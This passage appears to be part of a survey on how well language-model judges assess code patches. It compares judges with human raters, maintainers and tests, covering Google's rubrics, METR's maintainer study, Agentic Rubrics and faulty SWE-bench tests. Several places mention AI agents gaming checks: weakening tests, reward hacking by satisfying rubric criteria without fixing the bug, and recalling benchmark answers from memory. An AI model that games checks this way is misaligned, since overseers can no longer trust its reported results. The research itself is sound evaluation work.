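Shi and colleagues at Google measured how well they agreed with one another. Three of them rated 52 test-passing patches for five bugs that Google's sanitizers had reported. A sanitizer is a tool that checks a running program for faults such as data races and reads of uninitialized memory. Each rater read the bug report and the reference patch, wrote a rubric for the bug, and labeled its patches valid or invalid. Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for three or more raters, was only 0.31. Cohen's kappa for the three pairs was 0.19, 0.37 and 0.39.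 The raters had different ideas of the root cause, of how many unnecessary changes to tolerate, and of which requirements mattered besides correct behavior, and they sometimes misread the code.

Each rater also labeled the patches with a colleague's rubric, which separated the effect of the rater from the effect of the rubric. Pairs of raters using the same rubric agreed with a kappa of 0.53 to 0.84. When a single rater used two different rubrics, the two sets of labels agreed with a kappa of only 0.35 to 0.49. On these patches, changing the rubric altered the labels more than changing the rater did. However, there were only five bugs, so one badly worded rubric would affect about ten patches.

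In each of those pairs, one rater had written the rubric and knew its intended meaning. So the three raters went through their disagreements, agreed on a template, and wrote refined rubrics for three people who had taken no part in the study. These three people labeled the same 52 patches with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.66, about twice the original figure.

The wording of the question had a similar effect in *RXSynth* (2026), a collection of Java bugs that throw exceptions. Two annotators judged the same 170 repairs, and one accepted 28.2% of them while the other accepted 57.1%. They had understood the task as checking whether the repaired method could still throw the exception anywhere, although each patch addressed one particular place. When the criterion covered only that place, three language-model judges agreed with each other on 94% to 97% of the repairs. This doesn't show that the two human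 annotators would also have agreed more.

A strict enough rule can eliminate disagreement between annotators. In *Decided or Open?* (2026), two annotators labeled 104 items and agreed on every one. They counted a patch as correct only if it behaved like the developer's fix on every input that could reach the method. This rule leaves little room for opinion, but it also rejects patches that differ from the developer's fix only on unimportant inputs.

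Agreement is lower when reviewers have to separate root-cause fixes from symptom fixes. In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026), three raters labeled each of 305 patches written by two agents. All the patches had stopped the reported crash, passed the developers' tests and survived 12 hours of fuzzing, in which a program feeds the software mutated inputs to try to make it crash. The raters, graduate students with experience in security research, reproduced each crash and identified its cause before judging the patches. A majority of the raters labeled 57 of the 305 patches as symptom fixes. Pairs of raters agreed on 81% of one agent's patches and 86% of the other's, with kappas of 0.57 and 0.62.

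The paper attributes these middling kappas to the large majority of patches being root-cause fixes, and kappa does fall when one label dominates. But a pair of raters still disagreed on about one patch in six, so disagreements were nearly as common as the symptom fixes they were looking for, which made up fewer than one patch in five. Professional developers also disagree. Wu and colleagues cite an older study in which 35 developers reviewed 189 patches, and all five reviewers of a patch agreed on 62.4% of the patches.

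### Google's rubrics

Shi and colleagues' template has three parts: the root cause of the bug, a list of requirements for a valid fix, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable solutions. Their sample rubric concerns a C++ class with a new member that no constructor initialized. A valid patch must initialize the member to the value that means "unset", use an initializer in the class definition, and make the change in a specified file rather than work around the problem in the test.

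Google may have good reasons to prefer an initializer in the class definition, but requiring one is too strict if the only question is whether the bug is gone. Setting the right value in every constructor would presumably also stop the error.

Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the rubrics for 50 bugs. One developer edited each draft and a second checked the edits. They changed 44 of the 50 drafts. The median edit came to 14% of the draft's length, and the largest to 70%. The developers deleted text from 39 rubrics, reworded 14 and added to only 3.

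In 31 rubrics, the editors removed requirements that a fix didn't need, such as "changes must be minimal" or a demand for extra tests. In 10, they loosened requirements that fit only the reference patch. Nine drafts contained factual errors, including wrong diagnoses of the bug. Shi and colleagues infer that the model writes too many requirements rather than too few. That may be right, but an editor notices a wrong requirement more easily than a missing one, so the editors' three additions are weak evidence that the drafts were complete.

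### The judge's results on 115 patches

To test the judge, Shi and colleagues had Google's repair agent write 20 patches for each of the 50 bugs. Of these 1,000 patches, 504 passed the test that reproduced the bug. The researchers sampled up to three distinct passing patches per bug, for a total of 115 patches covering 48 bugs. Three authors independently labeled each patch using the refined rubric, then discussed any disagreements until they agreed on a label. The judge, again Gemini 2.5 Pro, received the bug description, the patch and the same rubric, but had no access to the repository.

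All the raters agreed on 81 patches before any discussion. The table shows the results for those patches, the 34 disputed ones, and all 115. The counts were calculated from the published rates and the published number of false acceptances.

| Measure | Unanimous (81) | Disputed (34) | All (115) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid patches the judge accepted | 33 of 35 | 8 of 9 | 41 of 44 |
| Invalid patches the judge accepted | 8 of 46 | 14 of 25 | 22 of 71 |
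| False rejection rate | 6% | 11% | 7% |
| False acceptance rate | 17% | 56% | 31% |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Recall | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.57 |

The judge rarely rejected a valid patch, but it accepted nearly a third of the invalid ones. Of the 52 patches it rejected, the raters considered 49 invalid, so its rejections were much more reliable than its acceptances. The judge is therefore useful for discarding bad patches before a person reads the rest, but unsuitable for merging patches without review.

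The kappa of 0.57 for all 115 patches is a better guide to how the judge would perform in use than the kappa of 0.75, because nobody knows beforehand which patches reviewers would dispute.

Shi and colleagues emphasize that 14 of the judge's 22 false acceptances were on patches that people also found hard. In 15 of the 34 cases where raters disagreed, a rater had overlooked something in the rubric, which a second reading can settle. Nine disputes were about unnecessary changes, eight came from ambiguous rubrics, and only two were about whether the code was correct. The judge's errors were similar. Of its 25 errors, 10 were overlooked requirements, 9 were about unnecessary changes, and 6 came from ambiguous rubrics. Checking the rubric one item at a time might reduce the oversights. For unnecessary changes, Shi and colleagues propose a general rule that any patch containing them is invalid.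 This would make the labels more consistent, but it would also reject some working fixes.

Human raters agreed with the final consensus more than the judge did, with an average kappa of 0.76 compared with the judge's 0.57. But each rater had helped to form that consensus, which raises their score. Before the discussion, the raters' agreement with each other was 0.60 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. A fairer test would compare the consensus with the labels of a fourth person who took no part in the discussion.

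Performing as well as a person may not mean much, because human reviewers often disagree with each other. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), three experts sorted 60 code-review comments into real bugs, valid suggestions and noise. Depending on the pair, two experts gave the same label to between 48% and 75% of the comments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with one of the experts on 72% of the comments, which is near the top of the human range, but it still disagreed with that expert on more than a quarter of them.

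#### What the rubric contributed

Shi and colleagues also ran the judge with the unedited draft, with a draft written without the template, and with the reference patch instead of a rubric. The error rates below follow from the precision and recall they report for all 115 patches.

| What guided the judge | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refined rubric | 31% | 7% | 0.57 |
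| Unedited draft | 27% | 34% | 0.38 |
| Draft without the template | 49% | 18% | 0.29 |
| Reference patch only | 41% | 16% | 0.39 |

The human edits reduced false rejections from 15 valid patches to 3, but the judge accepted slightly more invalid patches, 22 with the refined rubric compared with 19 with the draft. Precision still rose from 0.60 to 0.65 because the judge accepted 12 more valid patches. Shi and colleagues credit part of that rise to edits that stopped the judge from accepting invalid patches, but the counts don't support this. The counts fit better with the record of the edits, which shows that developers mostly deleted requirements and so gave patches fewer ways to fail.

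The judge rejected 219 of the 504 test-passing patches. About 61% of the rejections were for violating specific rubric requirements, which included coding style, design and memory management. Another 27% were for missing the root cause, 7% for an incomplete fix and 5% for introducing new problems. The judge mentioned compilation errors in its justifications for five rejections, although those patches had compiled and passed the test. A rejection therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the patch failed to fix the bug.

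#### Limits of the study

Sanitizers running on Google's own code found all 48 bugs, 44 of them in C++, and a single repair agent wrote every patch. A sanitizer report identifies the type of fault and comes with a failing test, which makes it much more precise than most bug reports from users. The sample also contains only patches that passed their tests, so it shows how the judge handles subtle failures. The judge's error rates on patches that fail their tests could be quite different.

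The raters co-wrote the paper but hadn't written the code they assessed, and they used the same rubrics as the judge. The kappa of 0.57 therefore measures how similarly people and a model apply a given rubric. If a rubric contained a mistaken requirement, the raters and the judge could both follow it, and this would count as agreement.

The rubrics also start from the reference patch, so the method suits benchmarks better than bugs that are still open.

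### Agreement on narrower questions

Judges make different errors when they decide whether a patch matches the developers' own. In *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*, the benchmark of kernel crashes, the judge takes a majority of nine votes from Gemini 3 Flash on whether an agent's patch has the same structure and logic as the reference patch. The paper compares the judge with manual labels for 79 patches from an earlier project. The judge accepted 20 of the 25 patches that people had called equivalent and 3 of the other 54, a false rejection rate of 20% and a false acceptance rate of 6%. Cohen's kappa, calculated from these counts, is 0.76.

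That result is somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose Gemini 3 Flash after it scored best of four models on the same 79 patches. The other three were only slightly less accurate, at 86% or 87% compared with its 90%. More importantly, the judge can be right about equivalence and still reject a valid patch that takes a different approach.

*Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) reports an even stronger tendency to reject on a related task. Its judge decides whether a model's merge of two conflicting edits matches the developer's. On 292 cases with human labels, the judge accepted no bad resolutions but rejected 35% of the good ones. Google's judge, which used rubrics that people had loosened to allow alternatives, tended to err toward acceptance. The three studies used different models and tasks, so differences in the judging target may not be the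 only cause. But a team that wants few false acceptances could reasonably start with a stricter target and accept losing some good patches.

### METR's study of maintainers

In March 2026, METR, a research organization that measures the abilities of AI systems, published a study of whether project maintainers would merge patches that pass SWE-bench's tests. METR didn't use a language model as a judge, but it measured how consistent the maintainers' answers were. This is relevant because "would a maintainer merge this?" is an appealing question to give a judge.

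METR recruited four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 patches for 95 issues, written by five models ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. They also reviewed 47 of the human patches that the projects had originally merged. METR didn't tell them which patches people had written. METR's earlier comparison, *Research Update* (2025), covered only 18 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff reviewed the patches.

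The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they would real contributions, and either accepted each one or requested changes. METR told them that the patches had passed an automated grader and asked them to ignore missing tests, because the agents had no instructions to write proper ones.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though all of them had once been good enough to merge. Most of the rejected patches were close, since the maintainers rated about 85% of all the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. METR treats the 68% as a baseline for the noise in the maintainers' decisions and divides every model's merge rate by it. A model with a 34% merge rate therefore gets an adjusted score of 50%.

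After this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points higher on the tests than with the maintainers, and 35 points higher without it. METR concludes that maintainers would turn down roughly half of the agents' patches that pass the tests, even allowing for noise.

There is good evidence that a gap exists. It appears in all three projects, and it remains when METR counts a patch as successful if the maintainer considered it more than 80% of the way to mergeable. The maintainers didn't become stricter or more lenient as they saw more patches for the same issue. METR also had them review 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests. Maintainers would accept a failed patch for only one of those issues, though the 31 patches weren't a random sample.

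The size of the gap is less certain. With only 47 human patches, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be between 54% and 80%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. A raw merge rate of 34% would be adjusted to 63% at the low end of that range and 43% at the high end. The adjustment also assumes that maintainers never accept a patch they should reject. If they accepted a tenth of such patches, the correct score for the model with an adjusted score of 50% would be about 41%.

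The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Because pytest had only one reviewer, its larger gap could reflect either the project's high standards or the reviewer's own.

METR notes that each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after review, and that better prompting might fix many of the problems. The issues were old, and the maintainers had no automated checks to consult and may have recognized some of the human patches. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the newest model in the study, and the figures may not hold for the much stronger agents of late 2026.

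#### "Would be merged" as a target

A judge that accepted all 47 human patches would disagree with METR's maintainers on 15 of them. Those 15 would count as false acceptances, even though the project had merged the code. If another maintainer reviewed the patches, or the same maintainer reviewed them on another day, some of these errors might disappear and others might appear. A more informative label would be the share of several maintainers who would accept the patch, and a judge could try to predict that share as a probability.

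Maintainers may also reject a patch that fixes the bug. METR asked them for their main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't resolve the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for instance because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of mergeable patches hardly rose, but many patches went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. A judge that predicts merges would therefore show little progress between the two models, while one that checks only whether the fix works would show a lot.

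The labels used to score a judge should therefore depend on what a company uses the judge for. Patches rejected for code quality should count as good if the company wants to know whether the bug is fixed, and as bad if it wants to merge patches without further edits. FrontierCode avoids some of this ambiguity by having maintainers write down what would block a merge before any agent submits a patch.

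### Merge decisions in real projects

Projects make merge decisions in large numbers as part of their normal work, but these decisions are much noisier labels than METR's. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, inspected 717 pull requests (proposed changes) that agents had submitted to popular open-source projects. Of the 353 rejected ones, only 36% showed clear signs that the agent's work had failed, such as failing tests or a reviewer's complaint that the change didn't work. Another 31% were duplicates, had gone stale or were rejected for some other workflow reason. The remaining 33% had no visible reason for rejection. If the patches in the workflow group were all sound, a perfect judge would accept them all and so have a false acceptance rate of at least 31% on these labels.

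A merge is uncertain evidence too. In 28 of the 364 merged cases, reviewers added their own commits before the merge, so the merged code was partly theirs. A merge may also involve little human judgment. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that, among agents' pull requests with any recorded review, 58% had reviews only from other agents. Maintainers may have looked at these pull requests without commenting, but where they didn't look, scoring a judge against the outcome partly compares one model with another.

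Who submits a pull request also affects whether it gets merged. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 659,501 pull requests in which the author's history and social ties with the project raised acceptance more than including tests did. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that the submitter's attributes were the strongest predictors of a merge, whether the submitter was a person or an agent. A judge shouldn't reproduce this pattern, and can't if it sees only the code.

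Agents are also at a disadvantage when reviewers know that an AI wrote the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed reviewers and found that 146 were less willing to accept an AI-written refactoring than a human-written one when both had passed the automated checks, while 21 were more willing. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that some maintainers close a pull request with no explanation except that it looks AI-generated. METR used blinding to prevent this kind of bias, but reviewers may still have recognized some AI-written patches by their style.

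Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRefine*, scored a judge at Meta against whether each patch landed in the codebase or was abandoned. The patches came from an agent that makes code run faster, so they weren't bug fixes. The researchers had a model repeatedly revise the judge's prompt to match past outcomes. On 43 patches that they hadn't used to write the revisions, the judge with the new prompt accepted 18 of the 20 that landed, up from 12 with the old prompt, and rejected 12 of the 23 that were abandoned, up from 11. But the researchers had used 26 of the 43 to choose among versions of the prompt. On the other 17, the judge with the new prompt accepted all 8 that landed and rejected 5 of the 9 that were abandoned.

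The judge accepted about half of the abandoned patches, though some of them may have been fine. Shahidi and colleagues gave a second model each patch with its outcome and asked it to explain the outcome or abstain. It abstained on 60% of the patches that the team had abandoned after review and on under 6% of those that landed. Reviewers had given a reason for 57 of the patches abandoned after review, but the reason was a problem visible in the patch for only 27 of them. The other 30 were duplicates, superseded work or stale patches closed by a cleanup program, so a better prompt could not have helped the judge predict their outcome from the code.

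### What reviewers can learn from reading a patch

Careful reviewers with no stake in the outcome can still miss faults, particularly if they don't run the code. Shahidi and colleagues gave two teams of engineers 56 patches by a coding agent, of which 36 had failed hidden tests. The engineers saw the title, the summary and the patch, and spent about five minutes rating each patch correct, incorrect or undecidable. One team rated 3 of the 36 failing patches incorrect, and the other 4. Across both teams, 54% of the ratings for failing patches were "correct" and 36% were "undecidable". The engineers were also hesitant about the 20 good patches, with one team rating only 12 of them correct and the other only 9.

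Some of the failures may come from overly strict tests, but at least a few of the patches had real faults that both teams could have found and mostly missed. A model that reviewed the failing patches, knowing the outcomes, pointed to specific defects in some of them, and four of the five claims that the researchers could check mechanically were right.

A judge that agreed perfectly with either team would have missed about nine in ten of the failures. When reviewers only read the patch, a judge's high agreement with their labels is therefore weak evidence that it can detect incorrect behavior. Their labels are more informative about qualities that tests don't measure, such as whether a change is needlessly large or follows the project's conventions, although reviewers disagree about these too.

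Correctness labels are more trustworthy when they come from people who ran the code. The raters in the vulnerability study rebuilt each program's environment and triggered the crash themselves, and they found 57 symptom fixes among patches that had passed every automated check. But the same paper cites a human review time of 16 minutes per patch, about three times what Meta's engineers spent, and each patch needed three raters.

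## Studies that compare judges with test results

Labels from tests cost less than labels from human reviewers. Once a benchmark has a working environment for a bug, a program can label thousands of patches as passing or failing, and repeated runs will nearly always give the same patch the same label.

In the simplest design, researchers run the tests on a set of patches, ask the judge for a verdict on each patch without showing it the results, and compare the verdicts with the results. This gives a false acceptance rate and a false rejection rate. When the judge returns a score, researchers often report the ROC-AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch scores higher than a randomly chosen failing one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

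In the other common design, an agent writes several patches for the same bug, the judge picks one, and researchers count how often its pick passes the tests. Picking at random gives a lower bound, and an oracle that picks a passing patch whenever one exists gives an upper bound.

A judge can be good at separating passing patches from failing ones across many bugs but bad at choosing the best patch for a single bug, or the reverse. If it gave every patch for an easy bug 0.9 and every patch for a hard bug 0.2, it would have a high ROC-AUC, because most passing patches are for easy bugs. But it couldn't choose between two patches for the same bug. Another judge might rank each bug's patches perfectly and still score all of them, including the failing ones, above the cutoff for acceptance. *SWE-RM* (2025) therefore doesn't evaluate judges on selection alone, and gives equal importance to accuracy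 and calibration. A calibrated judge's probabilities match the results, so about 70% of the patches it rates at 70% pass.

### Agentic Rubrics

In *Agentic Rubrics*, published in January 2026, Raghavendra and colleagues at Scale AI tested whether a rubric helps a judge select patches. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes the rubric. It receives the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix, and has 30 turns to search the code, open files and run commands. It can read the existing tests, but not the hidden tests, the reference patch or the project's history. It then submits weighted criteria on four axes:

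- file change (4 to 8 items), or whether the edits are small, local and sufficient
- spec alignment (3 to 6 items), or whether the patch does what the issue asks
- integrity (3 to 6 items), or whether the patch avoids weakening tests, renaming things widely or changing dependencies
- runtime (3 to 6 items), or whether the code would behave as intended when it runs

GPT-5 receives the issue, the rubric and the final patch, and does not run any code. It marks each rubric item as met or unmet, and the patch's score is the weighted share of items met. Raghavendra and colleagues withheld the agent's trajectory because earlier work had found that an agent's reasoning can sway a judge.

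Two open-weight models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, each wrote 16 patches for every task in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that developers had screened for fair tests. Raghavendra and colleagues compared the rubric with four other ways of choosing among a model's 16 patches for each task. One was a patch classifier, a plain judge in which GPT-5 read the issue and the patch and estimated whether the patch was correct. Another, self-consistency, picked the patch most similar to the other 15. For the last two methods, Sonnet 4.5 explored the repository as before but wrote either a test file or its own fix, and GPT-5 then compared that file or fix with each patch.

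| How the patch is chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Self-consistency | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Generated tests | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to a generated fix | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| Patch classifier | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Agentic Rubrics | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Oracle | 51.4% | 65.6% |

Qwen3-32B never wrote a passing patch for 48.6% of the tasks, so no judge could have succeeded on them. On the other tasks, choosing with the rubric gave a passing patch 79% of the time, compared with 72% for the patch classifier and 44% for random choice. Most of the improvement over random choice therefore comes from having GPT-5 judge the patches, even without the rubric, and the rubric adds another 7 percentage points.

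The rubric beat the patch classifier by 3.5 points for one model and 4.0 for the other, or about 18 and 20 tasks out of 500. Raghavendra and colleagues report an uncertainty of about 2.2 points for similar results, so neither lead is conclusive on its own. But the rubric came first for both models, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

The rubric method was also the cheapest of the three methods that explore the repository. Writing a rubric cost about 25 cents per task and grading each patch cost 0.3 cents, so choosing among 16 patches cost 29 cents in total. Generated tests cost 52 cents and the generated fix cost 74 cents.

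Across all of Qwen3-32B's patches, the rubric score had a ROC-AUC of 0.886 against the test results. The score ranks patches well, but using it to decide which ones to accept could still let through many failing patches, because fewer than a quarter of all the patches pass. If a cutoff accepted 90% of the passing patches and 20% of the failing ones, only 57% of the accepted patches would pass the tests.

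Failing patches lost marks on three of the four axes (file change, spec alignment and runtime) but usually did well on the fourth, integrity. As in the invented rubric earlier, the items that only require a patch to do no harm mainly raised every patch's score.

#### Repository access, rubric writer and grader

Raghavendra and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 write rubrics from the issue alone, without access to the repository. The success rate fell by 4.0 points to 36.6% for Qwen3-32B's patches and by 1.4 points to 52.8% for Qwen3-Coder's. The Qwen3-32B rate is slightly below the patch classifier's. A rubric that only restates the issue may therefore add little to what GPT-5 can infer without one.

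When Sonnet 4.5 had access to the repository, it wrote much more specific rubric items, which are easier to grade but can be over-specified. For a bug in SymPy's parser, one of these items requires adding a method called `visit_Compare`, while the rubric written without the repository requires only a change to the code that handles relational operators.

The choice of model to write the rubric made a larger difference. When GPT-5 graded Qwen3-Coder's patches without a rubric, the success rate was 50.2%. With GPT-5 still grading, rubrics by Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each raised it to about 54%. Rubrics by Qwen3-Coder itself and by Meta's Code World Model lowered it to about 45%, and those by Qwen3-32B to about 43%.

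Some of this loss comes from formatting. Qwen3-32B produced a valid rubric file for only 74.6% of tasks, and every patch scored zero when the file was missing or invalid. But if the choice of patch was effectively random on tasks without a valid file, the success rate on the other tasks was still only about 44%, so the criteria must also have been poor. Sonnet 4.5 wrote more than 20 items per task, about twice as many as Qwen3-32B, but length doesn't explain the difference, because Gemini 3 Pro did as well as Sonnet 4.5 with shorter rubrics.

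Changing the grader had little effect. GPT-5 mini reached 52.6%, and GPT-5 reached 54.2% at low reasoning effort and 55.0% at high, each with an uncertainty of about 2.2 points. A team with a limited budget would do better to spend it on the model that writes the rubric.

The rubric writer explores the repository before it has seen any patch, so it can't go back and read a file that turns out to matter to an unexpected solution. *Dockerless* (2026) addresses this by having the judge search the repository with tools while it assesses a particular patch, still without running the code.

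#### Rejected patches that pass the tests

Raghavendra and colleagues also examined patches that pass the tests but score below 0.7 on the rubric. For 100 tasks, they gave GPT-5 the issue, the reference patch and the hidden tests, and asked whether the rubric's criticisms were useful. It rated 54% of them useful, most often because the patch missed the root cause or an edge case. The other 46% included duplicate criteria and criteria that required one particular fix. When the rubric and test results agreed, GPT-5 rated 78% of the rubric's judgments useful.

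The 54% figure is weak evidence that the rubric finds real faults. GPT-5 had originally graded the patches, so it was partly reviewing its own judgments, and no person checked its ratings. The label "useful" also covers objections about unrelated files and possible slowdowns as well as remaining bugs, so an objection to a valid fix can still count as useful.

### Predicting the tests and combining judges

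Yadavally and colleagues at Amazon gave their judge much more help. It receives the hidden tests one at a time and predicts whether the patch would pass each one. In the main experiment, from January 2025, Claude 3 Opus judged one agent's patches for the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller and easier subset of SWE-bench. The judge received each changed function in full instead of the usual three lines around each edit.

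About 85% of the tests passed, so always predicting a pass would have been right 85% of the time, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 92%. The judge scored about the same. It predicted 84.8% of individual test results correctly, and its F1 score was 91.6%, compared with 85.3% for random guesses weighted by the pass rate. It also predicted a pass almost every time, doing so for 98.8% of the passing tests and catching only about 8% of the failing ones. When Yadavally and colleagues counted low-confidence predictions on long tests as predicted failures, the judge caught about 10% of the failing tests.

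They also compared several inputs for predicting whether a whole patch passes. The rates below follow from their published accuracy, precision and recall.

| What the judge sees besides the patch | Passing patches accepted | Failing patches accepted | Youden index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | 92% | 90% | 0.01 |
| Issue and hints | 88% | 77% | 0.12 |
| Reference patch | 81% | 42% | 0.39 |
| All hidden tests at once | 99% | 94% | 0.05 |
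| One hidden test at a time | 95% | 82% | 0.14 |

Yadavally and colleagues conclude that giving the judge one test at a time works best, because that input has an F1 of 82.1% and no other exceeds 60%. By the Youden index, giving it the reference patch is clearly better. The two measures rank the inputs differently because the share of passing patches, inferred from the published figures, was 69% for one test at a time but only 31% for the other inputs. A higher share of passing patches raises F1 even if the judge is no more accurate. Accepting every patch would give an F1 of about 82% for one test at a time and 48% for the other inputs.

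Claude 3 Opus could barely tell passing patches from failing ones when the issue was its only context. GPT-5 was much better as a patch classifier in *Agentic Rubrics*, so the Claude 3 Opus result is weak evidence about recent models. The problem with F1, however, applies to any judge.

Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation*, combined several prompts instead of improving one. They named their ensemble SWE-Judge, but it has no connection with the agent of the same name by Guan and colleagues. GPT-4o mini assesses the code in five ways:

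- it scores the code directly
- it reconsiders that score and its reasons
- it compares the code with a reference solution
- it writes tests and predicts whether the code would pass them
- it lists the key properties of the reference and checks for each one

The direct score comes in two versions, with and without the reference, which makes six prompts and 57 possible teams of two or more. For each dataset, Zhou and colleagues tried every team on 10 labeled examples, kept the team whose average score best matched the labels, and used it on that dataset.

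The comparison of the ensemble with test results covers only short, self-contained programs. On the HumanEval-X benchmark, the average of three correlation coefficients ranged from 0.58 for Go to 0.75 for Python. On 100 competition problems, which are harder, the average was 0.43, compared with 0.15 for ICE-Score, an earlier judge that uses a single prompt. Bug fixes in large repositories may be even harder to judge, because the relevant code is spread over many files.

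For bug fixes, Zhou and colleagues used human labels for the 189 patches from the older study of 35 developers described earlier. The ensemble's correlation with these labels was 0.775, compared with 0.25 to 0.45 for ICE-Score, depending on the coefficient. The ensemble agreed with individual developers slightly more than the developers agreed with each other (average kappa of 0.67 versus 0.60).

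Much of that result depends on the choice of team, since averaging all the prompts gave a correlation of only 0.61. With only ten examples for choosing among 57 teams, another ten might have led to a different choice. Most of the ensemble's prompts also need a reference solution, so it has the same limitation as Google's rubrics when a bug is still open.

### Rubric scores in training

Test results show whether an agent succeeded, but not which of its steps helped. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (April 2026), Huang, Yang and colleagues from ByteDance's Seed group and ETH Zurich used a rubric to supply that information during training.

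At each step of a bug fix, the agent proposes three or five actions. A judge scores each one on four equally weighted criteria: whether it follows a recommended workflow, gains information, strategically uses what the agent already knows, and avoids careless errors. The agent then takes the highest-scoring action. Runs whose final patch passes the tests go into a set of 500 examples used to fine-tune the agent's model. In a second version, the judge compares sequences of five or seven steps and their results.

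The rubric score is used to filter the training examples. It is a reward only in a loose sense, because the model never trains directly to raise it. Every run must also pass the tests, so a judge that scores too high can't add a failing patch to the training data.

Before this training, the model solved 28.0% of SWE-bench Verified. Training on runs selected by tests alone raised that to 36.6%. With the rubric, the model reached 39.3% when the judge chose among three actions and 42.6% when the judge chose among five. The two versions with longer stretches reached 40.2% and 40.5%. The five-action model made avoidable errors on 27.8% of tasks, compared with 32.7% for the tests-only model, and used about three fewer steps on average.

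The judge sees the reference patch, so it can prefer actions that move toward the right file. The comparison with tests alone doesn't show how much of the gain comes from this advantage and how much from the rubric. A judge with the reference patch and no rubric might have achieved much of the same gain.

Huang and colleagues also trained a stronger model, which solved 48.0% of the tasks before this training, compared with 43% for the judge's own model. It solved 46.8% after training on runs selected by tests and 50.6% after training with the rubric. These differences are small for 500 tasks, but they suggest that a judge given the correct answer can help train a model that is better at programming than the judge.

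These results don't show what would happen if an agent were trained with a rubric score as its reward. Raghavendra and colleagues leave that for later work. One of the difficulties they name is reward hacking, in which the agent learns to satisfy the criteria without fixing the bug.

### Errors in the tests

All these results depend on the assumption that the tests are correct. But tests sometimes accept bad patches or reject good ones, as the examples in the first section show, and three studies have estimated how common these errors are.

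In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write extra tests for SWE-bench tasks, at an average cost of $1.60 per task. They ran each new test on the reference patch and on agents' patches that had passed the original tests. When the results differed, two of the researchers reviewed the test and the patches by hand.

One bug was in seaborn, a Python plotting library, whose curve-fitting function couldn't handle missing data. The original test removed the x and y values from the same rows. An agent's patch dropped the missing values from x and y separately, then raised an error if the two columns had different lengths. The patch passed the original test but failed a new one in which only an x value was missing.

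The extra tests showed that the original tests for 36 tasks were inadequate. On those tasks, 28.4% of the passing patches in SWE-bench Lite and 15.7% in SWE-bench Verified were wrong. These rates cover only the tasks with inadequate tests, so they overstate the problem for each benchmark as a whole.

Yu and colleagues also found a fault in the program that reads the test logs. When a test's output ran over two lines, the program could record a comment such as "Regression for #9362" as the test's name and miss the real test. More than half the tasks in each subset had such errors in their test lists. Correcting the lists and adding the new tests exposed 345 patches that had wrongly passed. On SWE-bench Verified, the top two agents, which had scored 55.0% and 54.2%, both fell to 53.6%.

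Wang and colleagues studied the passing patches of three agents on SWE-bench Verified. They ran each project's full test suite instead of only the test files that SWE-bench uses, and 7.8% of the patches failed. In one Django patch, for example, the new code for encoding session data no longer matched the existing code for decoding it.

Wang and colleagues then used a tool called PatchDiff, in which GPT-4o mini reads the agent's patch and the reference patch and tries to write a test that only one of them passes. It succeeded for 29.6% of the passing patches. They inspected 77 of these by hand and found that 22 were certainly wrong. If the rest followed the same pattern, about 11% of all passing patches would be wrong, and the agents' scores would be about 6 points too high.

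Tests can also reject correct fixes. An OpenAI audit from February 2026 covered 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, usually in the tests and sometimes in the description. The tests required a particular implementation in 35.5% of the tasks and checked for behavior that the description didn't mention in 18.8%.

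OpenAI chose tasks that were hard for o3, and unfair tests make a task hard, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. Still, about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, have faults. A strong agent might fail only 100 tasks. If most of the faulty tasks are among them, many of its failing patches may be valid, and a judge that accepted those patches would appear to have a high false acceptance rate. Rates measured against tests, such as Li's for 35 agents, therefore become harder to interpret as agents improve.

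Errors in the tests also limit how well a good judge can score. Suppose 500 patches pass and 500 fail, 11% of the passing patches are invalid (Wang and colleagues' estimate), and 5% of the failing ones are valid (an assumption). A perfect judge would reject 55 passing patches and accept 25 failing ones, so its Youden index measured against the tests would be 0.84. A judge could score higher only by making some of the same mistakes as the tests.

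SWE-bench Verified is old enough that some models remember parts of it. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about the benchmark, and it got each of them to reproduce a reference patch or details of a task description from memory. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled one four-line change along with a comment in the code. A judge that isn't given the reference patch may therefore still remember the correct fix, and so may a model that writes rubrics. Both could do better on this benchmark than on new bugs or private code.

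### When a judge and the tests disagree

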